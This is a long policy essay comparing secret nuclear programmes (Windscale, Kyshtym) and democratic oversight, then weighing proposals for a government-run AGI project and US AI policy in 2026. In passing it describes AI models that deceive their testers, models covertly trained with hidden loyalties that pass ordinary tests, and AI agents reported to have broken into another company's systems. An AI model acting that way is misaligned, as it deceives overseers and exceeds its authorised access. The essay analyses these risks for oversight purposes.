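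Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist, brought the explosion to the West's attention. The Soviet authorities had confined him in a psychiatric hospital in 1970 and taken away his citizenship in 1973, while he was working in London. He had once turned down a chance to study the effects of the accident because he would have had to accept censorship and a ban on publication, according to a press review of his book that the CIA kept in its files. In November 1976 he mentioned the disaster in the British magazine *New Scientist*, and the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story. Medvedev then looked for evidence in Soviet scientific papers on radioactive lakes, plants and animals. The papers presented the contamination as experimental, but it covered areas far too large for an experiment.

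The American scientist William Stratton and his colleagues doubted Medvedev's account and thought rumour had probably exaggerated a series of minor incidents, but Soviet records that became available after 1991 showed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth, according to Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019). Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, using the same kind of Soviet papers as Medvedev, had already largely agreed with him in 1980.

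The Soviet government admitted the explosion in June 1989. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had relaxed censorship, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had made nuclear accidents a subject of public debate. The Soviet news agency said that officials had kept the explosion secret because the plant was military, and that there had been no casualties. In 1993, after the Soviet Union dissolved, a Russian law gave benefits to people harmed by the explosion and by the waste in the Techa.

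### What the CIA knew and did not publish

The CIA heard about the accident within eight months. NZPA's 1977 article *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* cites a report of 23 May 1958 that Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world fair had independently described an accidental atomic explosion as common knowledge in the Soviet Union. More reports followed from 1959 to 1961.

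Nothing reached the public until Richard Pollock of the campaign group Critical Mass filed a Freedom of Information Act request in September 1977. The CIA sent him 14 documents that November and withheld 15. Three of the 14 were a newspaper cutting and two items from a government digest of foreign broadcasts, and officials had censored the other 11. Pollock knew what to ask for because Medvedev had already described the accident.

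According to the Environment & Society Portal, informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture by 1960, and officials stayed silent to protect the nuclear industry's image and avoid questions about the Hanford plutonium works, which also stored waste in tanks. The agency's papers support only part of this. Some informants dated the accident to the winter of 1957 and others to the spring of 1958, and they disagreed about whether a reactor, stored waste or something else had exploded. In October 1978 a CIA official still called a massive explosion of stored waste "scientifically incredible" (CIA, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident*, 1978). The released documents suggest that the agency knew there had been a serious accident but was wrong about the cause, though the 15 withheld documents might show that others at the agency knew better.

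The evidence about motive is stronger for 1978 than for 1960. A panel of advisers had suggested that the CIA publish an unclassified account to correct exaggerated stories. The same official advised against it, writing that nobody was pressing the agency for more and that it could "get caught in the middle" because Americans were arguing about reactor safety and nuclear waste.

Congress did ask about the danger at home. In December 1977, Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the Energy Department to ask whether mishandled waste had caused the Soviet accident. An under secretary replied that the department's experts had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" in which radioactive waste exploded. The experts were probably sincere, but an accident of that type had already happened. In November 1990, 17 months after the Soviet Union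 admitted the accident, Congress ordered the department to identify the tanks at Hanford where rising heat or pressure might release waste.

### The two accidents compared

The table scores the accidents on the five behaviours of a closed regime's secret programs. "Yes" means that officials behaved in that way.

| Behaviour | Windscale | Kyshtym |
|---|---|---|
| Officials hide harm from the people harmed | Partly. They explained the milk ban but hid earlier leaks and the full findings | Yes. They moved people without explanation, though they posted some warnings |
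| Officials punish those who disclose | No known case | No known case over this accident, but Medvedev wrote about it only in exile |
| No outside body can compel information | Partly. MPs received a summary within a month but not the full report | Yes |
| No outside body can stop the program | No. Parliament could have refused the money, though it did not try | Yes |
| There is no later admission or redress | No. The Authority accepted liability within a month | Yes for 31 years, then an admission and a compensation law |

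British officials withheld important findings in the Penney report for 30.2 years after its completion, and Soviet officials did not admit to their country's nuclear accident until 31.7 years after the explosion. But Britain withheld the details of an accident the public knew about, whereas the Soviet government denied that its accident had happened. When American nuclear officials visited the Soviet Union in 1978 and showed their hosts a newspaper article about the Soviet accident, the hosts said they knew nothing about it.

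The reasons for disclosure also differed. British law required the government to open most of its files after 30 years, and it did so even though the same party was in power as in 1957. The government still withheld a limited number of papers on the fire, according to Hansard's *Windscale fire*. The Soviet admission depended on a leader willing to loosen the political system, and it might have come much later if Gorbachev's colleagues had chosen someone else.

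The first public account of Kyshtym, an article by Medvedev, appeared 19.1 years after the explosion. SHAMROCK, MKULTRA and the plutonium injections in the United States all took longer to be exposed. But Medvedev published abroad, and Soviet newspapers could not follow up his article, whereas the American exposures reached voters and legislators who could act on them.

Windscale was a military program in a democracy, and the public heard of the fire within days, so secrecy does not always remove every check. The case also shows that democracies do not always release the full facts promptly. Two cases are too few to establish how common either outcome is. They also cannot establish how much of the difference between Windscale and Mayak was due to the political system, because the sites differed in other ways. Milk from Windscale's neighbours went on public sale, while Mayak lay in a remote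 region closed to foreigners.

Other cases suggest that visibility to outsiders matters regardless of the form of government. The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl explosion within three days, after monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. The American government kept the Green Run at Hanford secret from 1949 until 1986, longer than the Soviet government concealed Kyshtym.

### Whether leaders fear later exposure

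Scholars disagree about what corrects secret abuses in democracies, if anything does. The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues in *Democracy Declassified* (2014) that leaders are more careful when they expect their decisions to be disclosed later, and that citizens are then more willing to trust them. Democracies need some secrecy to deal with foreign enemies, but it also lets leaders hide incompetence and corruption. He thinks democracies can manage this conflict if legislators, journalists and freedom of information laws can uncover decisions once secrecy is no longer necessary.

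Colaresi supports the argument with a statistical comparison of democracies. He finds that those with stronger oversight of national security had more public support for military spending and did better in international disputes. These results concern the benefits of trust, not how often leaders abused secrecy, for which he relies more on history. The exposure of Watergate led to Nixon's resignation. According to Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress*, the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels, reduced President Reagan's popularity and his power to pass legislation. The article suggests that the Senate's 2014 report on CIA interrogation might likewise make future presidents more careful, at least in the short term.

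Both scandals broke while the president responsible was still in office, which is not typical. In four of the eight American cases whose lags the previous section measured, the public learned the facts only after the president under whom the secret began had left office or died. He still had an election ahead of him in only two, Castle Bravo and Abu Ghraib, and he won it both times. Leaders who knew the 30-year rule had little reason to fear it. Macmillan, for example, died in December 1986, a year before the Penney report became public.

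Colaresi could answer that abuses prevented by deterrence would not appear in a list of exposed secrets. That is fair, but it makes his claim hard to test. CIA detention offers some support, because later presidents are not known to have reopened the secret prisons, even after Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back waterboarding. But Congress had by then restricted interrogation by law, so fear of exposure may not have been the reason.

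His argument also assumes that people want to know. Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, writes in her review of his book that many citizens and politicians have little wish to learn about covert operations, and that some who do know regret the responsibility. The public's long indifference to the plutonium injections supports her observation.

### Who controls the security agencies

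Jack Goldsmith, who led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003–04, argues in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that the presidency faced strong checks after the attacks of September 2001, while its counterterrorism programs were still running. Government lawyers objected to some programs, inspectors general investigated them, reporters exposed them and human rights groups sued. The Supreme Court ruled for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay in 2004, 2006 and 2008. Goldsmith thinks President Obama kept so many of his predecessor's policies because these checks had already corrected them and made them lawful.

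Michael Glennon, a law professor, starts from the same continuity and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. His *National Security and Double Government* (2014) borrows the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot's distinction between the parts of the British constitution that impressed the public and the parts that governed. Glennon thinks that in American security policy, Congress, the courts and even the president now mainly impress the public, while several hundred senior managers in the military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies make most of the decisions. Elected leaders seldom overrule these managers, which in his view is why policy hardly changed when Obama replaced Bush.

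Both men can explain the continuity, so it cannot decide between them. Attempts to change a program are better evidence. In March 2004 Goldsmith and other Justice Department lawyers concluded that part of the NSA's warrantless surveillance was unlawful. President Bush at first continued it without their approval, then agreed to changes when senior officials prepared to resign. The lawyers had constrained a secret program 21 months before the public learned of it. But they worked for the executive, so this was not concurrent oversight by an outside body. The bulk collection of telephone records also continued until 2015, with secret approval from the surveillance court from 2006. Snowden revealed it a year after Goldsmith's book appeared.

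Glennon's argument fits legislators better than presidents and ministers. The Church Committee found that Congress had been "seldom questioning the use to which its appropriations were being put" (quoted in ACLU 2011). Oversight was also weak when Udall did ask about Kyshtym, because he had to rely on the Energy Department's answer.

Elected politicians made some of the most important decisions to conceal. Macmillan personally ordered the rewriting of the Penney report, and President Ford telephoned senators to keep SHAMROCK secret. Politicians and their appointees also ended secrecy or secret programs. Hazel O'Leary opened the Energy Department's files, and Obama closed the CIA's prisons in his first week. These reversals would be hard to explain if security managers controlled policy as firmly as Glennon suggests. He allows for exceptions, though, and O'Leary's reversal came only after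 her department had resisted disclosure for decades.

### Dependence on insiders, and secrets nobody suspects

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Rahul Sagar argues that judges and legislators who must decide whether secrecy is justified usually learn the facts from the officials whose secrecy they are judging. Giving overseers more powers would not remove this dependence. Sagar concludes that leaks are often the only effective check, but an unsatisfactory one, because a leaker may be mistaken or pursuing a private quarrel. He would excuse a leaker only if the disclosure reveals wrongdoing on clear evidence, goes no further than necessary and avoids disproportionate harm to public safety, and the leaker is willing to be identified.

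The cases support him more consistently than they support the others. The judges in Reynolds and the surveillance court in 2011 depended on what officials chose to tell them, and even the Church Committee got its explanation of SHAMROCK only after a leak. The Penney inquiry shows that officials can investigate themselves quickly and candidly, but Parliament depended on the prime minister to publish the findings.

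Leaks are also harder to stop in a democracy. David Pozen, a law professor, argues that senior American officials tolerate many leaks because they benefit from them. Replying to him in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, Sagar (2013) attributes the leaks more to legal, technological and political limits on the government's power to stop them. If Pozen is right, officials could choose to be much stricter about an AGI project that frightened them, but if Sagar is right, the courts and public anger would still limit what they could do. Both explanations could be true, but neither applied to the Soviet press, which could not print a leak about Kyshtym.

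Pozen's earlier paper, *Deep Secrecy* (2010), classifies secrets by how completely officials hide them. A secret is shallow when the public knows that officials are withholding something, and deep when a small group of similar officials hides even that fact. Pozen places secrets between these extremes according to how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. He argues that deep secrets are harder to justify because outsiders cannot challenge them or even decide whether to look for them.

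The Kyshtym explosion was a deep secret for most people abroad, but not for local people who had watched officials burn villages. Once Medvedev had made it a shallower secret, Pollock could request the CIA's files, which he could hardly have done before.

The Penney report fits Pozen's argument less well. It became a shallow secret when Macmillan told the Commons that he was publishing only a less technical version. Any MP could then have demanded the original, but it stayed hidden for 30 years. Condon, another law professor, raises the related problem that governments also use shallow secrets to conceal illegal conduct. For example, Khaled el-Masri's abduction was already in the newspapers when the courts dismissed his case.

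A program can also be a shallow secret and contain deep ones. The British public knew that Windscale existed and that it had caught fire, but few people knew about the earlier leaks. Congress might similarly approve a national AGI project by name and vote on its budget every year without learning that a model had deceived its testers.

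## What is proposed for a government-run AGI project

### Four proposals

The best-known case for a government-run AGI project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have such a project in some form by 2027 or 2028. He thought AI companies, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture through defence contracts, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon, so the government would not have to employ the researchers directly. He expected the companies to "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks) and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, where they would be constantly monitored and less free to leave.

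Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence would make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that no start-up could stop Chinese spies from stealing it. He also argued that companies racing one another would not slow down for safety. He imagined officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months over ambiguous test results, just as intelligence arrived that China had stolen their models. He thought ordinary regulation would be too slow for such choices, though he was not confident that a government project would make them well.

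Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have been more accurate than his political ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay against events up to May 2026 and found that most of the technical predictions he examined had come true or were on course. But the companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions in funding, and the president had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Some of the deadlines run to 2027–28, so Aschenbrenner could still be right about the project.

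Five months after his essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a new Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China, and recommended two specific measures. The executive would receive money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the industry's supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Despite the name, the proposal looks more like a large procurement program than General Groves's secret army project, and neither measure would create an overseer.

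The consultancy Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project* in April 2025, after interviewing AI researchers and security specialists. The report also assumes a race with China, but argues that faster American research would help China as much as the United States until the laboratories can stop theft. It therefore recommends that the government slow China's progress and secure the laboratories before speeding up American research. The aim would be to develop AI-powered "denial capabilities", but much of the explanation is redacted in the public version.

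Gladstone's interviewees agreed that the United States could not hide such a project from China, because it would use so much energy. American voters would probably know about it too, so the government could at most keep its details secret.

Ackerman argues for government control from the left. He wants the state to use the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without compensating their owners. He calls this a question of sovereignty, because a few rich men control a technology they describe as potentially lethal, and the public cannot see inside their laboratories. He objects to a draft bill backed by Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

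Ackerman also distrusts the companies because they are embedding themselves in what he calls the Security State. But the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, so seizing the companies under it would put them under the executive branch, which includes the security agencies. Congress would have to pass a different law to put them under anyone else. The companies' owners would also sue, since the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

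### Oversight in the proposals

Aschenbrenner says little about oversight, but he does not want Congress treated as it was during the Manhattan Project. He expects Congress to fund the project and act as a check on it, and suggests in a footnote that the Senate should confirm its senior officials. Confirmation would let senators reject an unsuitable director, but they would not learn from it what the director did afterwards, and Congress could remove a director only by impeachment.

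Gladstone AI wants several leaders, each responsible for a different concern such as security or control of the AI, to approve any training run likely to produce a major weapon. A full-time ombudsman would assess the risk of losing control and have some authority over development. Once models became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to question one alone. The project would need to be able to halt if it suffered a serious security breach, if controlling the AI looked too difficult, or if oversight itself was failing. Gladstone wants these safeguards in place before anyone needs them, because a small group that already controlled a superintelligence could ignore rules added later.

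It also recommends that overseers talk directly to the researchers. Officials and researchers complained to Gladstone that some companies' policy staff filter what the government hears. A secret project's managers could filter what their overseers hear, as intelligence officials did with the surveillance court.

Most of these checks would operate inside the project. The ombudsman would report to its leaders, and the whistleblower protections that Gladstone describes in most detail cover researchers who give those leaders assessments that contradict their managers. The plan mentions how the leaders would answer to elected representatives only in a list of questions for the project's designers. It names nobody outside the project who could block a dangerous training run that the director wanted.

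Gladstone's security measures would also make dissent riskier. Staff would undergo intense vetting and continuous monitoring, and might have to hand over their personal phones for inspection. Gladstone recommends an executive order authorising the laboratories to dismiss people on the basis of background checks, partly to avoid lawsuits for wrongful dismissal. Some of this is reasonable protection against spies, but a manager could also use the dismissal power to remove an engineer who complained too often. The engineer would struggle to prove the real reason in court.

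Gladstone gives officials a selfish reason to accept outside checks. Other countries may have to choose between an American and a Chinese project, and Gladstone argues that they will trust the American one more if it is credibly accountable to voters. A promise that allies could not verify would do little to earn their trust, so this argument works only if the project gives some outsiders access.

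### Five forms of control and the checks each leaves

The state could control AGI development without owning a laboratory. The table lists five forms of control and how much of five outside checks would probably remain under each if the government classified its own part of the work.

| Form of control | Rival companies | Shareholder disclosure | Civil suits | Open records | Committee hearings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
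| Takeover of the leading companies | None at home | Ends | Only against the government, which can plead state secrets | The law applies, but not to classified files | Mostly closed |
| Exclusive state-led consortium | None at the frontier | Listed members still report, with gaps | Contractors have special defences | Only files that agencies hold | Closed for secret work |
| State monopoly of computing power | Only those the state supplies | Continues | Companies can sue over a refusal | Only the state's allocation decisions | Open, except on military uses |
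| Equity stake | Continue | Continues | Continue | Only the government's dealings | Open |
| Approval of releases | Continue, but officials can favour one | Continues | Continue, but companies may fear to sue | Only written decisions | Open, if officials admit to deciding |

A government takeover would bring the AI companies under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal agencies but not private firms. This would add little transparency if officials then classified the work. An exclusive consortium, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner expects, could be less transparent than an agency. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover records belonging to a privately run, federally funded study unless an agency had obtained them. Consortium members could therefore keep sensitive test results on their own computers, and requesters would have no right to them.

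Contractors also have protection from lawsuits. Since 1988 the Supreme Court has shielded companies that build military equipment to precise government specifications from many claims over defective design. The Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for complying with orders issued under it. If a consortium's model injured someone, the company might blame the government's instructions and the government might invoke the state secrets privilege.

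Listed companies must tell investors about serious risks, but secret work can weaken this duty too. Securities law lets the head of a national security agency, with presidential authority, excuse a company in writing from some accounting requirements. In 2006 President Bush gave the Director of National Intelligence the power to grant that authority. The current director leads the Super Intelligence Force.

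Under a monopoly of computing power, the state would control the chips and data centres rather than the people who build AI. Companies could continue their research but train a large model only if officials gave them the machines. The United States already controls part of the supply. Under a January 2026 licensing rule, officials approve the AI chip sales to China that it covers case by case, and the government takes a share of the proceeds, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026).

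An equity stake leaves the most checks in place, but it gives officials a reason not to use them. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, so the government would profit from helping the company grow (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). A regulator might then hesitate to delay a profitable model. A majority stake could also turn the company into something close to a state agency.

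### Where the United States stands in December 2026

The Trump administration has so far let AI companies police themselves. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, create internal teams, cooperate with outside auditors and set up an independent committee to supervise the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

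On 3 December officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will choose their own auditors, and no court can enforce the accord. The accord leaves existing outside checks in place but adds none that an outsider could use.

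The Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate federal policy, answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Fortune reports. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law against AI companies. If the administration decided on a national project, the Force would be a natural place to plan it, because it is led by the intelligence director and reports to the White House. This is speculation, and nothing the Force has announced suggests it is planning one.

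The small federal centre that tests AI models has become less open. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two former officials who said that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reports made by word of mouth would leave few records to request under the Freedom of Information Act. Critics fear that political considerations will alter the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. It has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

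Trump has talked repeatedly about buying into the industry, including in his TIME interview. Stan notes that OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake in July, though Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. By 1 December Trump was also considering a stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies need, but had not raised it with the company. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, objected that Nvidia did not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

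Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own a much larger stake. In June he announced a bill to impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the leading AI companies, payable in shares (Fortune, 2026). He argues that the government should own at least half of each company so that it can control them (NOTUS, *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes the bill but admitted that the idea appeals even to some conservatives (another Fortune article, 2026). The bill would come closer to a takeover than anything Trump has proposed, but Congress would debate it in public, and the companies would not have to operate in secret.

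### Approving releases without a formal decision

The government came closest to controlling frontier AI in the summer of 2026, when officials began to influence who could use new models. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. In early June Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary. Later that month Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them.

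On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the Trump administration's request, only customers the administration had approved could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Hours later Anthropic said that the government would let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes the vetting as unprecedented. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the latest models, but a White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. ChinaTechNews republished the article as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

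The legal basis for this control is mixed. The June order could not force a company to take part, but in the action against Anthropic, the Commerce Department used export controls and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios (2026) noted that the government usually treats foreign adversaries this way. The main export control statute, passed in 2018, lets officials restrict foreign nationals' access to sensitive technology even inside the United States. It also exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency in court and keeps information about licences confidential.

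By the time the administration made its request, OpenAI had seen all this happen to its main rival. OpenAI's consent was legally voluntary, but refusing would have looked risky. An informal request is also hard to challenge. Courts normally review only an agency's final decisions. If the White House says it has made none, a customer without access has no decision to appeal, and a journalist has none to request.

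Most of what the public knows about the arrangement came from the companies and anonymous sources. OpenAI said openly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", a complaint that might have been a crime inside a classified project. The episode shows how far officials can go without a new law and how useful it is that private companies can still object in public.

### Whether one project is safer than several

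AI governance researchers Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson think that merging Western AGI development into one project is "probably net bad", though they stress that this is a guess. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they argue that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but could either lengthen the American lead over China or provoke China to speed up. One project might be easier to protect against theft but would attract more determined thieves. They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power.

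Rival companies can check one another because they have the expertise to notice malpractice and a commercial reason to expose it. They can examine one another's models for what Hadshar and Davidson call secret loyalties, where someone has covertly trained a model to serve a particular person or group. A single project would have no such rivals in the West, and would probably work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. It could still have internal safeguards. Many companies might adapt its models for sale to the public, and the law might forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the project's leaders could abandon these safeguards more easily than a company can ignore its competitors, and Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop them once they were powerful enough.

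Their judgment depends partly on what would happen without a merger. They thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the harmful side of competition between companies. Two years later, the main federal response is an accord that the companies may ignore, which makes the alternative to a national project look worse than they hoped. But a government reluctant to regulate AI companies may also be reluctant to restrain its own project.

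Aschenbrenner answers that private control would also concentrate power, and in people nobody elected. He thinks it plausible that the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He writes that special corporate structures for restraining such people "collapsed the first time they were tested", probably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Democracies already trust governments with nuclear weapons, and they control those governments through laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders rather than by letting private companies own rival arsenals. He would rather rely on a chain of command that has lasted for centuries than on an executive's good intentions.

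This is a strong objection to leaving superintelligence with one company, but a weaker one to leaving it with several companies subject to law. It also relies on courts, legislators and officers. Secrecy weakens the checks that courts and legislators provide, and officers can stop an illegal order by refusing it only if their help is needed to carry it out. Aschenbrenner himself notes that a company head could mount a coup without employees' cooperation, because AI would by then do most of their work. The same would be true of a president whose AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials.

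Gladstone AI replies instead that a superintelligence under Xi Jinping would have no checks at all, and that even a flawed American project is therefore better. This argument would be persuasive if a single project made an American lead much more likely. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would, because they expect China to respond by working faster and trying harder to steal the models.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman object to the race itself in *The Manhattan Trap*. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, as supporters of a national project believe, China has a strong reason to stop the United States from getting it, by force if necessary. They argue that racing would therefore raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining democracy at home. They see this as a problem of trust, since both countries would be better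 off holding back if each trusted the other to do the same. The weak point is verification, because each government would need to know that the other was not secretly continuing.

### Alternatives to a national project

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes central control more generally. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argued that a global regulator for AI would be unwise and unlikely to work, because many countries would not give up a technology their rivals were developing. He prefers continuous communication and coordination among governments, developers and professional bodies. This would keep every check in the table but would not give anyone the power to stop a company from going ahead with something dangerous.

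In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that one or more companies develop AGI within rules set by government, with shares open to people and institutions around the world. Foreign investors would then have a stake in the project's success and some of the rights of owners. Disclosure to shareholders would matter more than under any form of state control, and investors could still sue. But shareholders are mainly interested in profit, and people too poor to buy shares would have little say. The host government could also still take over the company, though doing so would anger investors in many countries.

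The philosopher William MacAskill has explored an international project led by the United States and its allies. He and Hadshar drew on the example of Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network from 1964. The United States at first held 61 percent of the votes, which made joining acceptable to Washington, and its share later fell. MacAskill has also suggested that such a project should have a monopoly only over the most dangerous work, such as building AI that can automate AI research, while companies continue to build other systems.

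Partner governments could be a check if their inspectors worked inside the project, because the inspectors would not depend on the American president for their jobs. Their power to stop anything would depend on how the votes were divided, and a country with 61 percent can outvote all the others. Partner governments might also help keep information from the public. Aschenbrenner recommends an alliance like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly promised that neither country would use the atomic bomb against a third country without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945, so a foreign government had a say over the American weapon. Leading senators did not learn of the agreement until 1947.

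## Whether the conditions that restored accountability would hold

The secret programs that democracies eventually corrected had several things in common. Outsiders could understand the evidence once they saw it, and some belonged to institutions strong enough to defy the officials in charge. Those officials usually obeyed courts and subpoenas, elections brought in people with less to hide, and running the program gave nobody lasting power over the rest of the country. For each condition, the table gives a case where it helped and one where it was missing.

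| Condition | Where it helped | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can understand the evidence | Japanese scientists analysed the ash from the Lucky Dragon | Senator Rockefeller could not evaluate the surveillance program he was briefed on |
| Rival centres of power exist | The Senate committee published the facts about SHAMROCK over President Ford's objections | No Soviet newspaper could follow up Medvedev's article on Kyshtym |
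| Officials obey courts and subpoenas | Truman returned the steel mills on the day he lost | In 2005 CIA officials destroyed interrogation tapes although a court had ordered the agency to account for such records |
| Elections change who holds office | Obama ended the CIA's secret detention in his first week | Both British parties kept Chevaline secret |
| The program gives nobody lasting power | The army handed the atomic bomb program to a civilian agency in 1947 | J. Edgar Hoover kept secret files on politicians and ran the FBI until he died |

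These conditions made correction possible but did not guarantee it. All of them held for the plutonium injections after the first press report in 1976, yet the government did not agree to pay most of the victims' families until 1996. The list also rests on a small number of cases, so it is more useful for identifying where an AGI project would differ from those cases than for predicting what would happen.

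### Evidence that outsiders may not be able to interpret

Most of the evidence in the earlier scandals was easy to understand. Anyone could read the court order that Snowden leaked, and Welsome's readers needed no training to see what was wrong with injecting patients with plutonium without telling them. Evidence about an AI model may be much harder to interpret.

The law professor Ashley Deeks, a former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, calls this problem the "double black box" in her 2025 book, The Double Black Box. The outer box is official secrecy. Inside it is an AI system whose reasoning even its designers cannot follow. They know what data it was trained on and what answers it gives, but its knowledge is spread across so many numerical parameters that nobody can trace an error, such as mistaking a lorry for a missile launcher, to a particular one.

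Asking the system for its reasons does not solve the problem. In *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about the book of the same name, Deeks warned that an AI system may give an explanation that sounds sensible but has nothing to do with the real cause. Her interviewer, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, objected that people also invent reasons, often without realising it. Deeks replied that a committee can keep questioning a Treasury secretary until it gets close to the truth, which may be harder with a machine. Researchers are developing tools to trace how models work, but she expects these to make the models less opaque, not fully transparent. She also understands that systems that are easier to explain tend to be less effective, though she is a lawyer rather than a computer scientist, and technical progress could prove her wrong about this.

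Secrecy and the opacity of AI systems make each other worse. According to Patel's (2025) book review, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, government lawyers struggle to trace the data behind a secret system, especially when a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed or whether an AI tool produced an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

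Deeks wants Congress to pass a law modelled partly on the existing rules for covert action. The president would personally approve the riskiest uses of AI in national security and notify Congress of them. The law would also ban AI from nuclear command and control and create a joint committee on AI. She also suggests a board of experts with access to classified information. These measures would mainly open the outer box. But she expects that if committees regularly ask why a system chose one target over another, officials will have a reason to demand systems that can give some explanation. Congress could also withhold money until a system became more accurate.

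Patel, who co-directs a program on liberty and national security at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the covert action rules would transfer easily. Those rules were designed for distinct events that someone can report, but an AI system supporting commanders may run continuously, so Congress would have to decide which of its decisions mattered. Legislators might also lack the expertise to evaluate what they received. The first objection is weaker for an AGI project than for AI on the battlefield, because a large training run has a starting date and a budget, and a law could require notice before it began.

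Patel is more hopeful about publishing information. Congress has required officials to review important opinions of the surveillance court for release, and the released documents, though censored, have shown the public how some long-hidden programs worked. She infers that the government could disclose more about its use of AI than people assume. But she points out that the Trump administration has been cutting oversight staff. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Deeks suggests as a model for her expert board, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump fired its three Democratic members.

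Deeks assumed in her book that AGI was not imminent. She told Rozenshtein that if that is wrong, the problem would be similar but larger. The public might discover that a government had AGI without knowing what it could do.

Some misconduct would still be easy to recognise. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, nobody had to understand how the models reasoned to see that something had gone wrong. A model secretly trained to favour one politician would be much harder to detect, because it might pass every ordinary test.

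### Rival experts and rival institutions

Experts would need access to the model to find a hidden loyalty of that kind. A single national project would employ many of the people best qualified to look, and secrecy law would forbid them to say what they found. Experts elsewhere could study only weaker models. Japanese scientists could analyse the Lucky Dragon's ash in their own laboratories because the boat had brought it home, but outside experts could not examine a model that never left a classified network.

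In its analysis of a single Western project, Forethought suggests ways to stop one developer from pulling too far ahead. The leader might have to offer others cheap access to models almost as good as its best, and might also have to sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. Outsiders could then use strong AI to check the project's claims. A government that had classified the project to keep its technology from China would be unlikely to agree to either measure.

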